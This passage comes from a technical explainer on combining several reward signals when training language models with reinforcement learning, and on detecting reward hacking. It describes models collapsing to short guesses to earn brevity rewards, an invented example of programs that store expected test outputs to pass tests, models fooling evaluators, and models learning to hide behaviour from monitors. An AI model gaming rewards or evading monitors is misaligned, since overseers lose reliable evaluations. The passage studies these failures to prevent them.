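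In a milder setting, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found in *GDPO* that changing a reward's weight could have little effect. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. The model clearly began to write longer answers on the hardest benchmark only when the weight was cut to 0.25. Yuan and colleagues got a partial benefit from giving accuracy twice the weight of either format or length. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy after training was 45.9%, up from 37.5% with equal weights but still below the 55.9% before training.

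Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it preserves the weight. In the group of eight wrong answers, the advantages would be +w/2 and −w/2. In the two-action model, it leads to reasoning whenever the auxiliary weight, as a fraction of the primary weight, is below the success rate of reasoning. Li and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO on language models only with equal weights. They did not test it with a small auxiliary weight, which is more promising. But when Liu and colleagues dropped the division while training a model to call software tools, the model never learned the required format.

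### The minimum

If an agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 for correctness and another for brevity, taking the minimum of the two gives 1 only to answers that are both correct and short. This should stop the agent from neglecting either goal. But a correct answer that is too long then gets 0, which can make guessing the better strategy.

Suppose a group contains four careful solutions and four quick guesses. The careful solutions are all too long, and three of them are correct. One of the guesses is correct by luck. The table shows the GRPO advantages.

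| Answer | Number in group | Equal sum | Minimum | TAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1 | +2.00 | +2.65 | +1.98 |
| Short and wrong | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Long and correct | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | +0.54 |
| Long and wrong | 1 | −2.00 | −0.38 | −0.90 |
| Average guess | | +0.50 | +0.38 | −0.18 |
| Average careful solution | | −0.50 | −0.38 | +0.18 |

When the reward is the minimum of the channels, only the lucky guess gets any reward, and training discourages the three correct solutions exactly as much as the wrong answers. This probably explains the collapse in the brevity test. After training on the sum, Qwen3-4B's guesses were both short and correct 20.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the model trained on correctness alone.

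With the reward for negative answers, the minimum can give reward only on the roughly 5% of problems whose correct answer is negative. Qwen3-1.7B learned slowly from so little reward and stalled at 0.387. Qwen3-4B learned to give negative answers to 76% of problems.

The minimum is not always so bad. When Li and colleagues used it to train two Llama models on problems closer to their ability, with a limit of 128 tokens, both learned to reason within the limit and kept an accuracy of 55–62%, compared with 77% when only correctness was rewarded. The minimum also suits redundant judges better, since a good answer should satisfy all of them.

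### Constraints with adjustable penalties

A constraint sets a target for a channel instead of a fixed price. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, the reward is P + νA, and the multiplier ν changes after each batch of answers:

ν(next) = max{0, ν + 0.05 × (0.5 − share of answers that earn A)}.

The target is for half of the answers to be short. ν rises while fewer than half are short and falls once more than half are. This should prevent the agent from pursuing brevity far beyond what the designer asked for.

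When every answer is short, ν falls from 0.5 by 0.025 per update and reaches zero after 20 updates. The agent then earns reward for correctness alone. Yet Qwen3-4B ended with all its answers short and only 20.6% of them correct. The correction probably came too late. In a group of wrong answers, lowering ν changes nothing until it reaches exactly zero, because standardization cancels it like any other weight. By then the model had almost stopped writing long solutions, so training had few to reinforce.

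The constraint worked better on the Llama models, which kept accuracy above 60% with the brevity reward. A designer could also put the target on correctness instead of brevity, so that ν multiplies P. This would protect the more important channel, but it would not help in groups where every answer is wrong, because the answers would still differ only in brevity.

Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model did not make the sum work either. Qwen3-4B still collapsed to guessing when the penalty's coefficient was 0.01. With a coefficient of 1, it barely learned, and its accuracy in the brevity test rose only from 4.9% to 5.4%.

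### Normalizing each channel

Per-channel normalization stops a channel from dominating because its scores vary more. MO-GRPO, the method of Ichihara and colleagues, standardizes each channel within the group before adding:

A = Σᵢ (rᵢ − mean of channel i)/(standard deviation of channel i).

If K channels are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each channel's correlation with the advantage is 1/√K. Changing a channel's units makes no difference, so the designer doesn't have to tune the scales by hand.

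MO-GRPO worked well on the problem it was designed for. In the English-to-Chinese translation task, 5.6% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after training with MO-GRPO, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 14.7% for the original model. The language-model judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations over the original model's in 71.7% of comparisons, while the figure for GRPO was 33.2%. Adding the wrong-language penalty to GRPO had worked about as well, and combining the penalty with MO-GRPO raised the preference rate to 74.0%.

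Scaling the channels once, using statistics from an older dataset, also prevented the hack in the Japanese task. So the channels seem to need a sensible scale, but not a particular method of setting it. A fixed scale is less reliable when the data changes, because the mean and spread of the scores change too.

GDPO, from Liu and colleagues, also standardizes each channel within the group, then multiplies it by the channel's weight, adds the results and standardizes the total across the batch. This preserves differences that GRPO erases. Suppose a group has two answers and one earns no reward. GRPO gives the other answer the same advantage, 0.71, whether it earns one reward or two. Before the batch-wide step, GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for two.

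Liu and colleagues trained three models with a 4,000-token limit. On AIME, a mathematics competition, all three were more accurate with GDPO than with GRPO, but with either method they were less accurate than before training. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 63.7% to 56.9% with GDPO and to 54.6% with GRPO, while the share of its answers over the limit fell from 71.3% to 0.1% with GDPO and 2.5% with GRPO. Yuan and colleagues found a larger benefit from GDPO when they trained their version of Qwen3-4B on accuracy, format and length. Its average accuracy was 52.5% with GDPO and 37.5% with GRPO.

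But normalization doesn't remove the reward for an easy channel. In the group of eight wrong answers, the correctness channel contributes nothing because every score is 0. The brevity channel still gives +1 to the short answers and −1 to the long ones, as the sum does. GDPO can preserve the effect of a smaller weight in such a group, because it applies the weight after standardizing and its final step uses the whole batch. Even so, cutting the length weight to 0.5 made little difference to GDPO in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

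Giving the channels equal influence is also a decision about how much each one matters. Ichihara and colleagues note that equal influence can be a mistake when one objective, such as safety, is more important than another, such as style, or when one reward model is less reliable than the others.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), from Yuan and colleagues, changes the weights as training proceeds. It aims to stop channels that are already nearly perfect from crowding out those that still need work. For each channel i it computes three quantities:

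Sᵢ = softplus(5 × (average of all channels − average of channel i)),

Vᵢ = 1 + (standard deviation of channel i)/(average of channel i),

Pᵢ = softplus(−5 × recent improvement in channel i),

where softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is always positive. S is large for a channel that lags behind, V for one whose scores are unstable, and P for one that is stagnant or getting worse. With K channels, the weight is

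wᵢ = K × SᵢVᵢPᵢ/Σⱼ SⱼVⱼPⱼ.

Suppose accuracy averages 0.10 while format and length each average 0.95, and ignore V and P. The overall average is 0.667, so S is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for each of the others. The weights become 2.61, 0.20 and 0.20. A wrong answer with perfect format and length scores 0.39 out of 3, compared with 2 under the plain sum.

The results are for Qwen3-4B, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks. Here DRBO, an earlier adaptive method, gives more weight to the channels that are improving fastest.

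| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Plain sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the plain sum and was the only one of the four methods to improve on the untrained model. But its mean over all three channels was lower than the plain sum's, because it scored about 25 points lower on each of the other two. If format and length count equally, AMRP beats the plain sum only when accuracy makes up more than about 51% of the true reward, and it beats DRBO only when accuracy makes up more than about 73%. AMRP is clearly the best of the four for someone who wants correct solutions, but an owner whose software rejects badly formatted answers might reasonably choose DRBO.

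The rewards conflicted less in the other tests. On questions that required citations, AMRP raised the combined score for correctness and citations from 51.0 to 59.1 for Qwen3-4B and from 59.2 to 75.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also improved accuracy when Yuan and colleagues used it with GDPO or PPO. The gain was less than one point when helpfulness, correctness and coherence already improved together.

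AMRP cannot distinguish a neglected channel from a bad one. If a reward for negative answers started near zero and stayed there, AMRP would increase its weight, the opposite of what the designer needs. Yuan and colleagues warn that the method does not validate the rewards.

### Rewards that stop paying beyond a set point

Research on homeostatic learning suggests a way to stop an agent from overdoing one thing. Animals need enough food, water and warmth, but more is not always better. In a simple homeostatic model, each need i has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ\*. The total drive is

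D = Σᵢ (hᵢ\* − hᵢ)²,

and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces D. Suppose both set points are 10, and an animal has 4 units of food and 8 of water. One more unit of food reduces the drive by 36 − 25 = 11, while one more unit of water reduces it by 4 − 1 = 3, so food is worth more for now. A unit beyond the set point gives a reward of −1, which acts as a brake. The animal also can't gain by repeatedly creating a need and satisfying it, because leaving the set point costs as much as returning to it earns.

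Soft maximin rules give most of the reward for improving whichever channel is worst off. One version is

R = −Σᵢ e^(−rᵢ).

If two channels have values of 10 and 0, their plain sum is 10 and this reward is −1.00. If both have a value of 3, the sum falls to 6, but this reward rises to −0.10. In the first case, raising the 10 to 100 would add almost nothing to this reward, so one extreme score cannot outweigh everything else.

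Neither approach helps with an easy channel that is worth 0 or 1. Under the soft maximin formula, earning either reward raises that channel's contribution to R from −1 to −0.37, a gain of 0.63. The total is therefore the plain sum multiplied by 0.63, plus a constant, and GRPO removes both the multiplier and the constant. The rule that Li and colleagues found equivalent to the sum in training also passes each channel through a function that levels off at high values before adding. Qwen3-4B collapsed under that rule too.

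The brevity reward was already capped, so an answer of 9 tokens earned no more than one of 199. A cap removes the incentive to go further, but the agent can still collect the easy reward up to the cap and neglect the task.

A true set point would also penalize answers that are too short. Ichihara and colleagues used such a length reward for general instructions. It was highest within 10% of a reference answer's length and fell on either side. A quality score still outweighed it under GRPO, and Llama's length reward fell from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO kept the length reward at 0.42, but the model learned almost nothing, as its quality score rose only from 5.26 to 5.28.

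### Gating

TAG makes the primary channel a gate for the others. With one auxiliary channel, its reward is

R = P(1 + λA)/(1 + λ).

A wrong answer earns 0, whether short or long. With λ = 1, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct one earns 1. With several auxiliary channels, TAG replaces λA with the sum of λₖAₖ and λ with the sum of the λₖ.

Li and colleagues prove that this reverses the failure in their two-action model. Training ends with the agent always reasoning, however it started, if correctness is the primary channel, reasoning sometimes succeeds, and λ is positive. A short wrong answer can never get a positive advantage, because no answer in the group earns less. Like the proof that sums fail, the theorem concerns average updates and the end of training. Getting there can take over a million updates if reasoning rarely succeeds on its own and the two channels usually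 agree.

The proof also requires careful reasoning to be both short and correct at least as often as guessing. The language models did not meet this condition at first. Qwen3-1.7B trained on correctness alone was right 31.0% of the time but both short and right only 4.3% of the time, while guesses were short and right 11.9% of the time. With λ = 4, the average reward for its careful answers would have been (0.310 + 4 × 0.043)/5 = 0.096, less than the 0.119 for guessing. Yet accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% for every λ from 0.25 to 4, because the model learned to reason briefly. A moderate λ still seems wiser, since another model might not learn this.

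On Qwen3-4B, TAG shortened answers from 310 tokens to 175 on average, while pass@4 fell from 0.634 to 0.581. In programming, with a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds, TAG's pass@4 was 0.595, about the same as the 0.593 from rewarding correctness alone. The share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution rose from 16.4% to 21.5%. With the reward for negative answers, TAG matched the result of rewarding correctness alone.

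Even with gating, the auxiliary reward can lower accuracy. With λ = 1, a strategy that gives short answers and is right 51% of the time earns more than one that gives long answers and is always right. On the two Llama models, TAG with the brevity reward reached accuracies of 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for correctness alone. On the second model, the constraint and the better minimum runs reached about the same accuracy as TAG.

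Liu and colleagues had already used an equivalent gate. They added a length reward only for correct answers, which gives P + PA = P(1 + A). This is twice the TAG reward with λ = 1, and GRPO removes the factor of two. They tested it on DeepSeek-R1-7B, which scored 55.4% on AIME before training.

| Training method | Length reward | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% |
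| GRPO | Gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy under both methods, but far more answers broke the limit. Under GRPO, gating did not improve accuracy on the other four benchmarks, and lowered it by about a point on three of them. Gating and normalization therefore work better together here than either does alone. The gate also made the length weight more useful, because the share of long answers rose steadily as the researchers lowered the weight.

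When correctness is a matter of degree, the gate can open gradually. Verma replaced the search agent's five-part sum with

F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and the terms in parentheses keep their weights. The multiplier is 0 for an answer with no correct words, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. An almost correct answer can therefore still earn a little for using its sources well, which a gate that opens only for perfect answers would not allow.

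This formula also gates the penalties, so an agent that makes twenty needless searches is penalized for them only if it gets the answer right. That may be acceptable for wasted searches, but it would be dangerous for harmful actions. A penalty for deleting a user's files should apply whether or not the agent completes its task.

### What a gate assumes

The designer must know which channel is primary, and the agent must be able to earn that channel's reward at least occasionally. Verma warns that the agent will learn nothing from a gate if correctness is close to zero on almost every answer. The remedy is to start with worked examples, easier problems or partial credit, and add the gated rewards later.

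The primary channel must also be hard to hack. If a designer gates brevity behind a judge that accepts any confident answer, a short, confident and wrong answer earns the full reward. The gate then doesn't prevent hacking, and it may direct more of the agent's effort toward the judge's flaw, because every other reward depends on passing that one check. Choosing the wrong primary channel has a similar effect. If negative answers were the primary channel, a wrong negative answer would earn 0.5 and a correct positive one would earn nothing.

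Li and colleagues acknowledge that TAG does not cover tasks with several primary channels, or with none that deserves priority. They can still choose the primary channel based on a short training run on each channel alone, but this works only if at least one channel lacks an easy shortcut.

### Match the rule to the channels

A reward may need more than one rule. For example, a designer could take the minimum of two redundant correctness judges' scores, use it to gate the brevity reward, and subtract an ungated penalty for harm.

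| Kind of channel | Rule to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant judges of the same quality | Minimum, or the mean if extreme errors are rare | Whether the judges share errors, and how many good answers they reject |
| An easy extra that has value only when the main task succeeds | Gate, with a moderate λ | Whether the primary channel can be hacked, and how much accuracy the extra costs |
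| An extra reward for a task the agent almost never completes | Partial credit or easier problems first, then a gate | Whether most groups contain at least one success |
| Separate goals of similar importance, scored on different scales | Per-channel normalization | Whether equal influence is really what the owner wants |
| Separate goals that the agent learns at different speeds | Adaptive weights | Whether the lagging channel is worth improving, and what the others lose |
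| A quantity that should reach a certain level and stay there | Set point | Whether the agent can reach the level without doing the task |
| Harm that no success can excuse | Ungated penalty | Whether the penalty can outgrow every reward it opposes |
| A flawed extra, such as a reward for negative answers | Repair it or leave it out | Whether the agent does better without it |

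## Probe each channel before training and watch all of them during it

A gate protects the main task only if the designer chose the right channel as the primary one. Li and colleagues choose it with a short probe before the main training. They train a separate copy of the model on each channel alone and measure how far each copy's behavior moves from the original model's. The channel whose copy moved least becomes the primary one. They then discard the copies and start the main training from the original model.

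The reasoning is that a model often earns an exploitable reward by doing something it almost never did before, such as writing a bare guess or a program that prints a constant. Learning to solve more problems usually changes its behavior less, because it already writes solutions and only has to improve them.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

The probe uses KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model writes answer y, and π₁(y) the probability that the trained copy does.

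- **Reverse KL divergence** is the average of ln[π₁(y)/π₀(y)] over answers that the trained copy writes. It is large when the copy often writes things that the original model would hardly ever have written.
- **Forward KL divergence** is the average of ln[π₀(y)/π₁(y)] over answers that the original model writes. It is large when the copy has nearly stopped writing things that the original model often wrote.

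Suppose the trained copy writes a bare guess half the time and otherwise answers as the original model did. The table shows how the two measures vary with the original model's rate of bare guesses.

| Bare guesses by the original model | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.69 |

The original model's answers contain almost no bare guesses, so the forward average reflects only the fact that its usual answers have become half as likely, which gives ln 2, or about 0.69. Half of the copy's answers are bare guesses, and the rarer a guess was in the original model, the more it adds to the reverse average. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a new behavior takes up a share ε of the copy's answers and the rest stay as they were, the forward measure cannot exceed −ln(1 − ε), however strange the new behavior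 is. The reverse measure has no such limit.

Forward divergence is better than reverse divergence at detecting a lost behavior. In one simulation, the original distribution had two peaks and the trained one kept only one, which gave a forward divergence of 8.31 and a reverse divergence of 0.69. A designer who worries that training will erase a useful skill should calculate both divergences.

### What the probes found

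Li and colleagues trained each probe for 300 steps and measured its divergence per generated token on 256 held-out prompts. The ratios in the table compare each auxiliary probe with a correctness probe on the same model and task.

| Model | Auxiliary reward | Reverse KL, auxiliary probe | Reverse KL, correctness probe | Reverse ratio | Forward ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 200 tokens | 3.47 | 0.29 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
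| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 4.25 | 0.18 | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 60 ms | 0.82 | 0.069 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 3 ms | 1.11 | 0.069 | 16.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 200 tokens | 4.18 | 1.01 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 60 ms | 0.69 | 0.040 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 3 ms | 0.82 | 0.040 | 20.6 | 13.2 |

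By the reverse measure, the auxiliary probes moved 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness probes, so the test selected correctness every time. The forward measure would have failed on brevity, giving a tie on the smaller model and the wrong answer on the larger one.

Probing takes a moderate amount of compute. Each probe ran for 300 steps with batches of 32, while the main runs took 500 steps with batches of 256, so a probe processed about 7.5% as much data as a main run. Each probe also gives the designer a model that has pursued only one channel. Its outputs show what the shortcut looks like, and its score shows how reliably an agent can earn that channel's reward. For brevity, counts from the untrained model had given a wrong estimate of that reliability.

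The distances call for some caution, because the correctness reward was the same in both mathematics tests, yet its probe on Qwen3-4B moved 1.01 in one and 0.52 in the other. If that difference is ordinary variation between runs, a ratio of 2.8 is not a wide margin, and a designer who sees a ratio that small should repeat the probes.

Dividing by length also greatly affects the result for brevity. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B wrote about 9 tokens per answer when it collapsed to guessing and 310 when trained on correctness alone. If the probes' answers had similar lengths, the brevity probe moved about 4.18 × 9 = 38 per answer and the correctness probe about 1.01 × 310 = 313. On these estimates, a per-answer test would have made brevity the primary channel. Li and colleagues reasonably divide by length to make short and long answers comparable, but the proof about new behaviors concerns whole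 answers, not tokens.

### Small movement does not clear a channel

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a channel can move the model little and still be a poor guide to the true reward. Their test assumes that at least one channel has no shortcut that the original model rarely takes. In their two-action setting, a probe that ends up always taking one action has a reverse divergence of −ln p, where p is the probability of that action before training, so the test favors actions the model already tends to take.

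Suppose one channel rewards a confident tone, which the model already uses in 90% of its answers, and another rewards correctness, which requires careful reasoning that the model uses in 5%. The confidence probe would move −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and the correctness probe −ln 0.05 = 3.00, so the test would rank confidence as the dominant channel. A broken check that gives every answer the same score would rank even higher, because GRPO learns nothing from equal scores and that probe would not move at all.

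In practice the probe may detect somewhat more than this. Before training, 64% of Qwen3-1.7B's programs finished within 3 milliseconds, yet the probe for that reward still moved 16 times as far as the correctness probe. A large movement is a good reason to inspect a channel, but after a small one the designer should still check that the probe raised its own reward and that people think its answers improved.

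### Log every channel and every combination

Once the main training starts, the total reward is the least informative number to watch, because very different answers can earn the same total. In the mathematics run where Yuan and colleagues saw the total rise while accuracy fell, counting which rewards each answer earned would have shown that short, well-formatted wrong answers were replacing correct ones.

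Averages for each channel are better than a total, but they don't show how the channels overlap. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with their gate and the brevity reward, 28.2% of its answers were correct and 55.0% were brief, so anywhere from zero to 28.2% could have been both. Counting each combination shows that 16.4% were correct and brief, 11.8% were only correct, 38.6% were only brief, and 33.2% were neither. Short wrong answers were the most common kind even though the gate gave them no reward.

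In most of the runs that failed, the auxiliary reward rose before correctness fell, so that rise can give an early warning. But the designer has to keep monitoring, because a model can move in and out of a shortcut. With a brevity reward, Qwen3-30B-A3B's median answer shrank from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, then grew again and fluctuated for the rest of the run. Shorter answers raised accuracy early on, because fewer of them hit the length limit, but final accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when the model was trained on correctness alone.

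Logging simple features of behavior, such as answer length, also helps. When Llama-3.2-3B collapsed to guessing on very hard problems, its accuracy fell only slightly, but its eight-token answers were easy to notice.

### Reading a log

When training reward rises while evaluation results fall, Verma advises checking the components of the reward first. In an invented example of such a check, a developer trains a model to write programs, with three equally weighted rewards, each 0 or 1, for passing a set of training tests, running fast and including comments. A larger set of hidden tests includes all the training tests but never affects the reward. Every 100 steps, the model writes one program for each of 1,000 held-out problems.

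| Step | Training tests | Speed | Comments | Total reward | Hidden tests | Pass training tests but fail hidden ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.73 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 1.93 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 2.39 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.62 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

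The total reward never gives a reason to stop. The hidden-test score peaks at step 200, but its one-point fall by step 300 could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about two points. The last column gives clearer evidence, because the share of programs that pass the training tests but fail the hidden ones rises from 4% to 11%, about six times the standard error. The developer should stop at step 300 and go back to the version from step 200.

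The reward for comments is unlikely to be the cause, because it rose fastest at the beginning, when the hidden-test score was improving, and has barely changed since. The rewards for speed and the training tests both keep rising as the hidden-test score stalls, so the developer counts the combinations.

| Training tests | Speed | Programs at step 200 | Of these, pass hidden tests | Programs at step 300 | Of these, pass hidden tests |
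|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fast | 240 | 215 | 360 | 255 |
| Pass | Slow | 220 | 205 | 160 | 155 |
| Fail | Fast | 260 | 0 | 260 | 0 |
| Fail | Slow | 280 | 0 | 220 | 0 |

There are still 260 fast programs that fail the training tests, and that number would have risen if the model were giving up correctness for speed. Instead, the group that earns both rewards has grown by 120 programs, but the number of those that pass the hidden tests has risen by only 40. The developer should therefore suspect the training tests. Reading a few of the programs that fail only the hidden tests might reveal that they store the expected outputs instead of computing them, which would also make them fast.

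In this case, the developer needs better tests. Rewarding speed only when a program passes the training tests would not help, because the bad programs pass them. If the 260 fast failures had multiplied instead, the tests might be sound, and making the speed reward conditional on passing them would be the right fix.

This depends on having enough held-out problems. With 36 instead of 1,000, the standard errors would be about five times as large, and even the nine-point fall between steps 200 and 400 could be chance. Verma reports that the ranking from a 36-sample evaluation changed when the evaluation was expanded to 500 samples.

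### Train on a signal or keep it as a test

Adding the hidden tests to the training reward gives the model a better incentive, because a program that stores the answers to the old tests no longer earns anything for correctness. But it also makes passing the hidden tests weaker evidence that a program works.

Suppose that 40% of programs are correct, and that the hidden tests pass all of these and 5% of the incorrect ones. A program that passes is then correct with probability

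0.40/(0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 93%.

Now suppose that the model trains on the hidden tests and learns to write incorrect programs that pass them half the time. If 40% of programs are still correct, the probability falls to

0.40/(0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50) = 57%.

Training on the hidden tests might also raise the share of correct programs well above 40%, which would make it worthwhile. But the developer couldn't tell from the hidden tests, because their pass rate could rise whether or not more programs were correct.

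A compromise is to train on part of a trusted signal and hold out the rest. A small part can be enough. In the experiment where a model learned to fool four evaluators, showing an evaluator the answers to 10% of the training problems kept accuracy stable. Holding out a different kind of evidence, such as an expert's review of 100 programs, is better than splitting one set of tests at random, because both halves of the set share their author's blind spots.

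If the primary channel is badly flawed, training on a better signal is usually worth losing that signal as a test, provided that some independent check remains. A scarce and expensive signal is more valuable as a test when the primary channel is fairly sound. Using a signal to decide when to stop training also makes it a slightly less reliable test, because choosing the best of many versions favors lucky scores. The final measurement should therefore use fresh problems. Training against a monitor that looks for misconduct can also make it less reliable, because penalizing what it flags can teach a model to hide the behavior.

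### Does the brain keep its reward calculation out of training?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that the brain has a separation of this kind. In this account, a learning subsystem that includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum acquires its useful content during an animal's life. A much smaller steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, computes the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Evolution built in the rules for computing these rewards, and the rewards largely do not train the regions that compute them.

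Byrnes gives the example of a camper who wakes to see a huge spider. If the fright adjusted the camper's whole brain to make such frights rarer, the visual system could stop recognizing spiders. The steering subsystem also has its own sensory processing. For instance, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead without relying on what the visual cortex has learned.

The best support comes from *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review of recent cell atlases of the mouse brain. The atlases show that neuron types are most varied in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex and other learning regions mostly repeat a small set of types. Chen and Macosko argue that specialized cells suit fixed, evolved circuits and repeated ones suit general learning. They also cite experiments in which stimulating particular groups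 of cells in the deep regions produced thirst, itch or nausea.

This evidence is indirect, because a region with many cell types could still learn from reward. It is also not independent, since Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a remarkable synthesis, which shows that the idea interests others in the field but adds no data. The proposal is plausible but unproven, and a direct test would have to measure whether reward changes the connections that compute it.

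Such regions would not stay fixed either. Chen and Macosko note that puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of innate drives, though they regard these changes as evolved adjustments, unlike learning in the cortex. The nicotine brake, which lies partly in the midbrain, also weakens with long-term use.

Protecting the reward calculation from training would prevent only one kind of failure. A calculation that is working normally can still reward the wrong things, as the brain does with rich food. A fixed calculation can also go out of date. Caribou still time their migration by day length, although climate change has shifted when their food plants grow. A developer who freezes a reward model faces the same problem, and has to revise the model between training runs using evidence that the agent has not trained on.
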